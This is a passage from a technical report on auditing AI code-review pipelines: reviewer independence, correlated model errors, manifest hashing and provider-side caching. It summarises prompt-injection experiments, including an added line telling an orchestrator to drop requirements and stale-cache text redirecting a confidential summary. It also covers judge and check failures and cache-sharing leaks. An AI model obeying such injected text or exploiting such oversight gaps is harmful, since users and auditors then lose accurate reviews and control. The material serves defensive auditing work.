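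The researchers next attacked the step before signing. They added one line to the request, telling the orchestrator to withdraw, rewrite or omit a requirement. Unsafe commits with signed handoffs rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. All of these commits followed from a list that was already wrong when the harness signed it. The rule about exact quotations did not prevent this, because the malicious line was part of the request the orchestrator received.

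Chen and colleagues propose adding checks between extraction and signing. The most effective one searches the request for words such as "must" and blocks signing if no listed requirement covers a sentence containing one. On the recorded runs, the checks blocked every unsafe commit caused by the added line. They also blocked 45.8% of the requests without an attack for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b.

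Only four of the 22 unattacked requests refused for Qwen3-8B would have succeeded. Seven would have led to unsafe commits, and 11 would have produced no decision. The perfect result against the attack is a best case, because some of the words used in the checks came from the attack templates and the attacker did not adapt. The experiment tested only small models, not leading ones, but a trial of GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on 12 tasks showed the same weakness.

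If the reviewer in the login review received the customer's original request along with the specification, the reviewer could notice a requirement missing from the specification, and an auditor could compare the two documents later. Both checks still rely on the original request being authentic.

Software can also change an item in a harmful way between two signed steps. Zheng and Yang simulated a system in which a gateway approved each action and a permit covered the exact action carried out. The system still allowed harm in 65.6% of the attacks because nothing checked how software changed the action in between. If the software replaces the approved bank account with another, the permit covers a payment to the wrong account.

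### Correct files and blank steps

The reviewer model reads text that the harness produces from a file, and some harnesses shorten that text. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, cuts tool outputs at 100,000 characters by default, according to *TurnCost* (2026). That is around a hundred times the length of a typical output, so the limit would rarely affect a small diff. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a more aggressive design that replaces a file's contents with a line such as "Read file (142 lines, 4,831 chars)" and moves long outputs to separate files that the agent can open later. If a log records only the digest of a file that the reviewer opened, an auditor cannot tell how much of the file was in the model's context when it reached its verdict.

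Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found an accidental and much larger loss. They studied a research pipeline in which a language model judges individual steps from recorded agent runs. A program called a renderer turns each run into a text packet for the judge. Agents often leave the text of a message empty and put the whole action in a structured field for tool calls, but this renderer copied only the text, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged were blank. Every packet still matched its recorded hash, because the hash was computed from the rendered packet, which already lacked the actions.

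The judges' answers did not reveal the cause. When packets ended at the step in question, Claude Opus 5 declined to decide on all 26 blank steps where the hidden action contained an error. GPT-5.6-terra marked 20 of those 26 as wrong, but it also marked as wrong 13 of 27 blank steps where the hidden action was correct.

The omission also changed the result of an experiment on whether a judge flags more errors when it sees the rest of a run. With the defective packets, Claude Opus 5 made 15 more flags on wrong steps and 2 more on correct steps when it saw the later context, a difference of 13. After the researchers restored the tool calls, the difference fell to 2. Most of the apparent benefit had come from later text that made up for the missing tool calls.

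A code-review harness could fail in a similar way. In a diff, a line that starts with a minus sign is a deletion. If a formatter mistook those lines for a bulleted list and removed them, the reviewer would see no deletions, but the digest of the original file would still match `h_diff`. An auditor could catch this by reading the complete first request.

Xia and colleagues propose four obligations for software that prepares a judge's input, with a test for each. In some tests, they replaced the judge with a stub, a small program that recorded what it read, to see which bytes would reach the judge.

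| Obligation | What went wrong in the pipeline | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Required content survives rendering | The packets omitted every tool call | Render an action that exists only in a structured field |
| Checkers cover their requirements | Two checkers accepted a tool result that answered no call | Violate each requirement deliberately |
| A failed check stops later use | The stub read a packet from a failed build | Make a check fail, then run the next steps as usual |
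| The judge reads the bytes last checked | The stub read a packet that had changed after the check | Change a file after it passes |

### Checks that missed errors or stopped nothing

The pipeline's developers wrote two checking programs separately, both from the same plan with ten requirements. Both programs accepted the real packets. Xia and colleagues then damaged the data in 38 ways to see which violations each program would catch. One requirement was that tool calls and results match one to one. Both programs checked that every call had a result, but neither checked that every result had a call.

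One of the programs also contained a hash comparison that could never fail. It loaded a packet, hashed the text to get the expected value, then hashed the same text again and compared the two. A useful comparison needs an expected value that someone recorded earlier. The plan required both programs to check the copies the judge would read, but one ran before those copies existed and the other read the archived originals.

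A check can also detect a problem without stopping the steps that follow. In one test, the program that built the packets left out a tool call and exited with an error. The researchers ran the remaining steps anyway, and all of them succeeded. The next step compared each packet with its hash, and the defective packet matched because the failed build had computed the hash from the defective text. The stub then read that packet.

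The same could happen in the login review. The harness might find text from the author's transcript in the reviewer's prompt and report an error, but a script that ignores the error could start the reviewer anyway. The manifest would still match the contaminated prompt. The operator therefore has to make the next step depend on the check passing, and an auditor should test this by making the check fail.

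### The gap between check and use

A program may check a file, then read it a few seconds later, assuming it has not changed. If another program alters the file in between, the check was correct but no longer applies. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability.

Agents have many such gaps because they act in separate steps. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 realistic tasks in which an agent makes at least two dependent tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier one, though the flaw appeared in far fewer actual runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that the defences in *Mind the Gap* reduced the flaw's rate from 12% to 8%.

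The login review has at least two of these gaps. The first is between hashing `change.diff` and using it. Reading the file only once closes it, unless the reviewer later reopens the file with a tool. The second is between the review and the merge. Hossen notes that some systems fetch a code branch by name after a person has approved it, so they run whatever the branch contains by then. To close the second gap, the merge server should compute the digest of the diff it is about to apply and compare it with `h_diff`.

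Xia and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem when they changed the line endings in a packet before the pipeline copied and checked it. The check converted all line endings to one form before hashing, so it passed even though the stub later read different bytes from the ones hashed. This particular change is usually harmless.

The researchers also built 19 fault cases and added controls in stages. Stopping the pipeline after any failed step kept 11 from reaching the stub. Checking the exact files again before use stopped four more, including three packets that had changed after copying. Adding a check for tool results without a matching call stopped another three. The remaining fault was an old script that never ran.

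This suggests that simple failure handling can help a lot. However, the evidence comes from one pipeline. The researchers chose it because they had already found the blank steps, and they knew its code when they wrote the faults. Their results do not show how common such defects are elsewhere. The four tests are still cheap to run on a review pipeline because they need no live model calls.

### Harmless changes also break the match

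A mismatched hash does not by itself show tampering. Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without changing its meaning, and separately installed a minor update to a dependency. The system made exactly the same decisions after each change, but the manifest check rejected both versions. Comparing hashes reveals a change but can't distinguish a corrected typo from sabotage, so someone has to look at what changed.

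Covering more files produces more of these alarms. In the repositories that Hossen studied, an approval based on the main file alone would have needed renewal at 246 of 5,251 commits. Covering every file that the run reads would have raised this to 542, or about one commit in ten. An approval for the whole commit would have needed renewal at every commit. If operators receive too many requests, they may start to approve them without reading.

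A digest of the complete first request covers more than any other entry in the example manifest, but it is the hardest to compare between runs. In the Claude Code request captured by Paixão and colleagues, the harness had inserted the date and the working directory. `h_req` would therefore change each day even if nobody edited anything, so there is no approved value to compare it with. The digests of the system prompt and the tool definitions are more stable, as long as the harness records the date and other changing details separately.

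Separate digests also help an auditor find the cause of a mismatch. In the main study by Su and colleagues, the mismatch always identified the component they had altered. If `h_tools` changes after a harness update, the auditor can read the new tool definitions and decide whether they matter. If the diff no longer matches `h_diff`, the safest response is a new review, because a one-character change can alter what the code does.

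## Independence: separate context and separate errors

Suppose the login review passes every check on its record, with a complete manifest and a reviewer that received only the specification, the diff and the test log. The operator may then call the review independent. To a customer, that could mean context independence, where the author's reasoning did not reach the reviewer, or error independence, where the reviewer does not tend to make the same mistakes as the author. A pipeline can have either property without the other.

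### A review that does not depend on the author's transcript

Let $X$ be the declared inputs, $T$ the author's transcript and $R$ the review. The reviewer has context independence if

$$P(R \mid X, T) = P(R \mid X).$$

Under this definition, someone who already knows the declared inputs could not predict the review any better by reading the author's transcript. The author's reasoning still affects the review by shaping the diff, which is the only route the definition allows.

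Two author sessions could produce the same diff even though only one author noticed that a restart resets the count of failed logins. If the operator runs many reviews after each session, context independence implies that the share of passes will be the same in both groups of reviews, apart from chance.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced an older version of this idea in computer security, called noninterference. SRI, where the theory originated, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing done in the first can influence what is later visible to the second. The original model was a deterministic machine with secret and public users, where a public user had to see the same outputs whatever the secret users typed. In a review pipeline, the author corresponds to the secret user and the reviewer to the public one. Unlike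 the original model, the definition above compares probabilities, because a language model's output is partly random, and permits influence through the declared inputs.

McLean argues in *Security Models and Information Flow* that such models treat causes properly only if they count programs as inputs. This applies to the harness too. If the author can edit the script that builds the reviewer's prompt, information can pass through the script from the author's session to the reviewer's, so $X$ has to include the script.

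### When the diff argues the author's case

Neither a clean context nor context independence rules out reasoning that the author puts into a declared input, for example by writing in a code comment that the reset on restart is acceptable. The comment is part of $X$, so the equation can still hold exactly. An operator can then truthfully claim context independence, but the claim is of little use on the question of restarts.

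A stronger claim separates the code $C$ from the author's notes $N$, such as comments, commit messages and summaries:

$$P(R \mid C, N) = P(R \mid C).$$

An auditor can test whether the notes affect the verdict by running the review many times with them and many times without them. This doesn't require the author's transcript. If the pass rates differ, the notes have an effect, which may be legitimate, since a good comment can explain why odd-looking code is correct. One compromise is to get one verdict without the notes and another with them, and record both.

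There is little direct evidence on how much such notes influence a reviewer. The closest is a pilot from an earlier report, which *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes. The pilot had a worker, a verifier and a director, in that order. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. This is a brief account of one pilot, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

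The UT Austin slides recommend that roles exchange original files instead of summaries, because summaries lose source links, qualifications and open questions first. In the login change, the effect of restarts is one such open question.

### Errors can coincide without any contact

For a given kind of fault, let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the events that two reviewers miss it. Their errors are independent if

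$$P(M_2 \mid M_1) = P(M_2), \quad\text{and so}\quad P(M_1 \cap M_2) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2).$$

For an author and a reviewer, the equivalent test is whether the reviewer misses the author's faults more often than comparable faults from elsewhere.

Suppose the author and reviewer use the same model, and its training inclines it to treat server restarts as unimportant. A reviewer with a clean context may then accept the diff for the same reason the author did, even without seeing the author's reasoning. Conversely, a different model that receives the author's full transcript lacks context independence but may still have different weaknesses.

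The cost of shared errors depends on their correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two reviewers with equal miss rates always miss the same faults. If they miss faults with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both miss one is

$$P(M_1 \cap M_2) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In this example with invented numbers, two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is $0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.21 = 0.195$. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, the first reviewer would miss 300. The second would catch 210 of those if the errors were independent, but only 105 if they were correlated.

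A very different reviewer does not help much if it is weak. If it missed 60% of faults and its errors were fully independent, the joint miss rate would be $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, only slightly below 0.195.

Reviewers' errors can be correlated simply because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose two reviewers always catch the easier half of the faults, and each independently misses 60% of the harder half. Each misses 30% overall, but the probability that both miss a fault is $0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$, twice the 0.09 expected if their errors were independent across all faults. The correlation between their errors is about 0.43.

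### What a session record can support

A session record is evidence about context independence only. It lists the declared inputs and, if complete, shows that the operator supplied nothing else. Detecting hidden influence from the provider requires testing the model's behaviour. Error independence concerns how often reviewers miss the same faults across many changes. A record of one review cannot include the faults the reviewer missed, because nobody knew about them when the harness wrote the record.

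The model's name in the manifest gives a hint. If the author and reviewer used the same model, an auditor should expect some shared errors, and if they used different ones, the auditor can look for published measurements. Measuring the correlation directly requires giving both reviewers a set of changes with known faults. However, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely low, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

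### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Engineers faced the same question long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. The method was expensive, but LLMs now write programs cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments.

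The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The researchers gave students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students wrote 27 versions, each of which passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs.

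Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 cases expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced programmer of such systems made some of them too.

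Knight and Leveson warn that their result concerns one small program. They conclude that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. One of their possible explanations, which is especially relevant to code review, is that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common misconceptions. In the login pipeline, the author runs the tests before the review, so the remaining faults may be ones that are difficult for models in general.

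### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

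Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so a measure of their similarity has to correct for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed such a measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capability rose. When they had nine models judge other models' answers, the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The evidence is correlational and the similarity measure uses multiple-choice answers, but the results give a reason to doubt a reviewer that closely resembles the model whose work it reviews.

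These studies used models that are now old. More recent work measures the effect on groups of judges, using the effective number of independent votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right in almost every case. Differences in difficulty, as measured by disagreement among human annotators, explained only 6.8% of the panel's overall shortfall in accuracy.

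Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a larger group of leading models, the error correlation was about the same for models from different companies (0.42) as for models from the same company (0.40).

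Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong, accurate judges will all seem to get it wrong, and this matters most for judges that make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues tested this by adding random label errors and found little effect, but they used weaker models.

Leading models and small open models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A reviewer's value depends on both its accuracy and how different its errors are. None of these studies measured how often models miss the same faults in code.

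### Does a clean context find more errors?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested separate sessions directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed every item under four conditions, with three runs of each. A program compared the findings with the planted errors and calculated precision (the share of findings that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors found) and F1, which combines the two.

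| How the model reviewed the item | Precision | Recall | F1 | p-value against new session, item only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | – |
| Once, in the session that wrote it | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| New session, item and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| A second time, in the session that wrote it | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

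A review in a new session did better than a second review in the old one. The paper's first version also reported that the new-session review beat a single review in the old session. That advantage came from the first run and is no longer significant in the corrected version, which excludes one run that Song could not verify. The study therefore supports a narrow recommendation that teams wanting a second review run it in a new session.

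Even this comparison has problems. The new-session reviews were in English and the same-session reviews in Korean, and the matching program compared both with Korean text. The model that reviewed its work in the old session had also seen the original request, so the two kinds of review differed in more than access to the author's reasoning. The program counted genuine faults outside the planted set as false alarms. The study used only one model, and every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

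### Does a different model find more?

Song's follow-up reused these 360 reviews and added 540 by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of any single reviewer, 32.3%, but this was not significantly higher than Claude's 28.6% in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, scored 24.0%.

Pairs of reviews showed a clearer difference. One new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by Claude. The difference was statistically significant, but the mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was a stronger reviewer, rather than because the pair used two different models. GPT-5.4 alone matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 and found a lead of about four percentage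 points, which was not significant.

The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude matched 56, GPT-5.4 matched 64, and 65 were missed by both. If the models' misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Claude's three runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the run with 56. Depending on the runs used, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. Claude's new-session review had the highest F1 on code, but GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance. The follow-up uses the same planted errors, Korean text and unaudited matching program as the original study, and all the items came from one model.

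GPT-5.4 ran in a harness that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. GPT-5.4 did not mention the answer files in its findings, but it may still have been able to read them. A manifest of the session's starting state would have helped to settle the question.

### A new session, another model or another organisation

For a routine change, a new session with the best available model may be enough. It removes the author's arguments, which are the most specific source of bias, and a session record can provide evidence of this. Song estimates that a review processes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical authoring session. Tsui, whom Song cites, found that 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else supplied the same text. A new session presents the diff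 as someone else's work. However, the reviewer still has the same training and may share the author's misconceptions.

People who want a different model are worried about those misconceptions. In Song's data, two new-session reviews by Claude both caught 52% of the planted errors that at least one of them caught. The overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But using a model from a different company guarantees little independence, given the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured. Another model also raises its own false alarms. About 9% of the false alarms in Song's cross-model reviews seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, such as a claim that a real software feature did not exist.

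Before paying for a second model, an operator could test it on past changes with known faults and count how many faults it catches that the first model missed. Ordinary tests can also help. One that restarts the server between failed logins will expose the fault in the running example even if both models overlook it.

Using a new session or a new model for the review does not resolve a customer's distrust of the operator, because the same operator still writes the reviewer's instructions, decides which reviews to repeat and pays for them. IEEE Standard 1012 (2025), which covers the verification and validation of systems, software and hardware, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA uses the same three categories. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examined the Space Shuttle's software, explains what each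 requires.

| Kind of independence | Requirement for a human review team | Equivalent in the login review |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Its members did not develop the software, and they form their own view of the problem | The reviewer does not receive the author's reasoning and does not rely only on the author's tests |
| Managerial | A separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when | Someone other than the operator sets the instructions and decides when to repeat a review |
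| Financial | The developers do not control its budget | The operator cannot stop an unwelcome review by refusing to pay |

Context independence is only part of technical independence. The National Academies also want reviewers to use their own tools or to check shared ones separately, because a faulty tool can hide the same error from both teams. In the login review, the test log comes from a shared tool. If the author's test setup never restarts the server, a reviewer who relies on the log will miss any error that appears only after a restart.

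The National Academies say that embedded review, in which reviewers work inside the development team and report to the same managers, can "only barely be thought of as independent". A reviewer agent inside the operator's own harness is in a similar position, even if its context is clean. But the US Air Force found that the further a review team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

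An outside organisation may still share the author's errors if it runs the same model. A human reviewer's errors might differ more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from code review, and these were older models, so the numbers do not carry over directly. But a customer paying for an outside review should ask which model or person will do it, as well as which organisation.

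## What the provider's servers can hide

A session record is evidence of context independence only if the provider added nothing to the reviewer's context. In the running example, the harness may have sent exactly the specification, the diff and the test output, and recorded a digest of every byte. But the provider's servers then build the input that the model processes, and they can add text or reuse stored state. They also determine which model answers.

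### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

A server can keep the results of earlier processing in a KV cache. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and uses them when it processes later tokens. By default, OpenAI stores these numbers for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. Customers cannot clear this cache, but its entries expire within 24 hours. On GPT-5.6 and later models, customers can avoid the cache by setting a request to "explicit" mode and marking nothing for caching. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the Messages API caches only on request, while Anthropic's managed agents always use a cache.

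OpenAI also saves each response for 30 days by default. According to its guide to conversation state, a later request can continue from a saved response by giving its identifier. That request contains only the new message, so `h_req` does not cover the earlier conversation. To prevent the reviewer from continuing the author's conversation, the operator can set `store` to false for the author's calls, so that no response is saved, and omit response identifiers from the reviewer's calls. The manifest should record both settings. OpenAI charges for every earlier token in a chain of responses, so an unexpectedly high token count could reveal a link missing from the manifest.

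Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI treats `store` as false whatever the request contains. Separate conversation objects still persist until someone deletes them. Data on a provider's servers does not necessarily reach a model, though. For example, OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can hold prompts for 30 days or more, but OpenAI uses them to enforce its policies, and nothing suggests that a reviewer model would receive them.

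Some chat products save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. OpenAI's table of what its API stores does not list this kind of account-level memory. An operator who runs reviews through a chat product would have to check that product's settings separately.

According to OpenAI's caching guide, a hidden system message always comes before the developer's tools and instructions. The guide describes the contents only as instructions from OpenAI, and notes that changing the reasoning effort can rewrite some of them. The operator cannot hash this text, so even the best manifest for a review on OpenAI's servers cannot cover the whole input.

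Summarising on the server is easier to control. When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI can replace the earlier part with a shorter encrypted item, but only if the request enables this. The harness can hash the encrypted item, but neither the operator nor the auditor can read it. A review of one small diff should fit in the model's context without a summary, so leaving the feature off is simplest.

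The model that answers may also differ from the one requested. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several recent models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and that developers can arrange a retry on another Claude model. Anthropic marks the point in a reply where the model changed, but later turns in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model without a marker. A harness that only looks for markers would record the wrong model for those turns. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, records the served model for every reply, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

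A classifier might mistake a review of login security for an attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending flagged requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, to the less capable GPT-5.2 and showing the change in the request logs. OpenAI's newer documentation describes temporarily revoking access and returning an error. Returning an error suits an audit better, because a review that stops is harder to overlook than one done by a weaker model.

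Even if the model name is correct, the customer cannot see which weights the server loaded or at what numerical precision. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a form of quantisation, saves memory but changes some outputs.

### A rejected step that stayed in the cache

*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) is the clearest experiment on retained state. Zhang and Yang ran open-weight models on their own machine to study agents that try a step, have it rejected and carry on. The application deletes the rejected step from its transcript, but if the software running the model keeps the session's KV cache and appends new text to it, the model still conditions on the deleted step.

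In the main test, the agent had instructions to send a confidential summary only to "finance-desk". A tentative step then added text naming another recipient, "red-canary". The application rejected the step and removed it from the transcript. The agent then received a final request to choose a recipient and deliver the summary.

To show that the cache caused any change, the researchers kept the final message fixed and varied only the cache. Let $f(K, x)$ be the recipient the model chooses when it has cached state $K$ and receives the tokens $x$. They compared

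$$f(K_{\text{stale}}, x) \quad\text{with}\quad f(K_{\text{fresh}}, x),$$

where $K_{\text{stale}}$ comes from the conversation with the rejected step and $K_{\text{fresh}}$ from the transcript without it. In every case, they checked that $x$ was identical token for token and did not contain the name "red-canary". The model always chose its most likely next token, so chance played no part. If the recipients differ, only the cache can be responsible. Without these checks, the rejected text might still have been in the request, and the result would have been an ordinary prompt injection.

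Two further runs served as comparisons. One restarted the model without any cache, and the other left the rejected text in the prompt.

| Run | What the model had besides the final message | Sent to the wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Stale cache | Cached state that included the rejected step | 25 of 63 |
| Rebuilt cache | Cached state from the remaining transcript | 0 of 63 |
| Full restart | The remaining transcript, processed again | 0 of 63 |
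| Rejected text left in | The whole conversation, including the rejected step | 25 of 63 |

The 63 cases combine seven models with three sources for the text (a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message) and three strengths of wording. In every case, the model made the same choice whether the deleted step remained only in the stale cache or was still visible in the prompt. A direct order to use the wrong recipient worked in 10 of 21 cases, and a neutral statement of the name worked in 7.

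Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B chose the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Phi-4 and Seed-OSS-36B never did.

The stale cache was also longer, and the extra length might have caused the wrong deliveries. To test this, Zhang and Yang kept the length the same and replaced only the tokens that named the wrong recipient with neutral ones. All 25 wrong deliveries disappeared.

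The three resistant models still had the rejected step in their caches, so the paper distinguishes what a cache contains from how it affects the model's decisions. If the cached state matches the transcript, the model will decide every input as it would after a full restart. But a model can make the right decision on every test input and still hold the deleted text. An auditor who finds that a reviewer's verdicts look unaffected therefore has weaker evidence than one who finds that the cached state matches the transcript.

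Developers can trigger this fault without doing anything unusual. Zhang and Yang reproduced it with the ordinary way of reusing a cache in Transformers, a widely used library for running models, and the rollback function of LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangGraph correctly removed the rejected step from its own records, but the agent still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases across five models. LangGraph does not guarantee that the model's cache will be reset, so each part worked as documented and the fault came from combining them.

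Warning the model to ignore rejected content reduced wrong deliveries from 25 to 14 out of 45. Three repairs eliminated them: rebuilding the cache from the transcript, cutting it back to the last accepted point, and restoring a copy saved before the rejected step. Each repair affects only one session, so an operator does not have to clear the cache for everyone.

In further tests covering messages, payments, emails, file deletions and password uploads, the stale cache changed 128 of 180 decisions by the four susceptible models. The effect persisted with random sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, Phi-3.5-mini chose the wrong recipient in 178 of 180 runs with the stale cache and in none with a rebuilt cache.

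The comparison is strong evidence of cause, but 25 in 63 does not estimate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the cases and deliberately kept the cache, and most of the models are small and old. They also tested a rejected step within one agent's session, not an author and a reviewer. In the running example, an operator who hosts a model might delete the author's transcript but keep the session's cache and start the reviewer on top of it. The reviewer's request would match `h_req` exactly, but the author's opinion about restarts could still affect the verdict.

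### Caches that match exact text

Ordinary prefix caches do not have this fault. Widely used serving systems such as vLLM and SGLang look up cached state by the exact tokens in the request. In a standard chat model, the keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the cached state for a matching opening is the same state the server would otherwise recompute. Deleted text is not in the new request, so the lookup cannot match it. An author and a reviewer with the same opening instructions can share the cached state for those instructions without the reviewer learning anything about the author's reasoning.

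OpenAI's documentation describes this kind of exact matching, so its prompt cache would not have this fault if it works as documented. Zhang and Yang did not test commercial services and list caches hidden inside them as unknown, so their results are not evidence that any commercial service has the fault.

### What cache audits can and cannot reveal

Outsiders can often detect a cache because a cached prompt usually gets a faster response. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) had one account send a long random prompt and another send a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared the second prompt's response times with those for new random prompts. In September and October 2024, they detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of the 8 shared a cache between all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported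 their findings to them.

A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. Accounts that used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, did share caches at all three. Shared text turned up in all of the tests between these accounts at Groq and in 4.8% of them at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

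Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, traced such sharing to relays that forward many customers' requests under one provider account. Their basic test takes four requests:

1. Alice sends a long random prompt.
2. Bob sends the same prompt from another account.
3. Alice repeats it.
4. Bob sends an unrelated prompt.

The provider reports how many tokens of each request came from the cache. The pattern $[0, h, h, 0]$, with $h$ above zero, shows that Bob reached the state Alice had created. The pattern $[0, 0, h, 0]$ shows that the cache worked but Bob could not reach it. Without Alice's second request, a zero for Bob could also mean that the server had cached nothing.

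On OpenRouter, Sun and colleagues found caches shared between accounts for 12 of the 28 model labels they tested, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. On one route, they recovered eight consecutive positions of a planted secret by guessing each one in turn and checking whether the guess was cached. Hiding the faster response that a cache hit produces does not fully solve the problem. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports that a hit also shortens the wait for other requests in the queue, so their senders can detect it.

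These privacy risks have little to do with a reviewer's independence. With exact matching, a shared cache can reveal that someone sent a text, but it does not put that text into anyone else's context. The author and reviewer in one pipeline will normally share a cache, because OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace. On OpenAI's service, an operator can separate them by giving each role session its own cache key.

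An auditor could still use the reported cached-token counts to look for rehearsals. If the reviewer's first request is presented as the first review of the diff, but the provider reports cached tokens up to the end of the diff, then someone in the same organisation has recently sent the same material, perhaps to try out the review in private. A careful operator could avoid a cache hit by changing one character at the start of the rehearsal prompt, so a count of zero doesn't rule out a rehearsal.

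### Planting a marker

A direct way to look for leaks is to put a random string in one session and search for it in another. LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* includes two such tests. In the memory test, a user gives the agent a secret in session A, a user in session B asks whether the agent knows it, and a second model judges the answer. In the file test, the agent writes a string to a file in session A and tries to read it in session B. The software checks the tool results rather than the agent's account of them.

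For the login review, the auditor could plant a new marker in each of 300 author sessions, start a reviewer after each one and search for the marker. Suppose none of the reviewers produces it. If the true leak rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no leak is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

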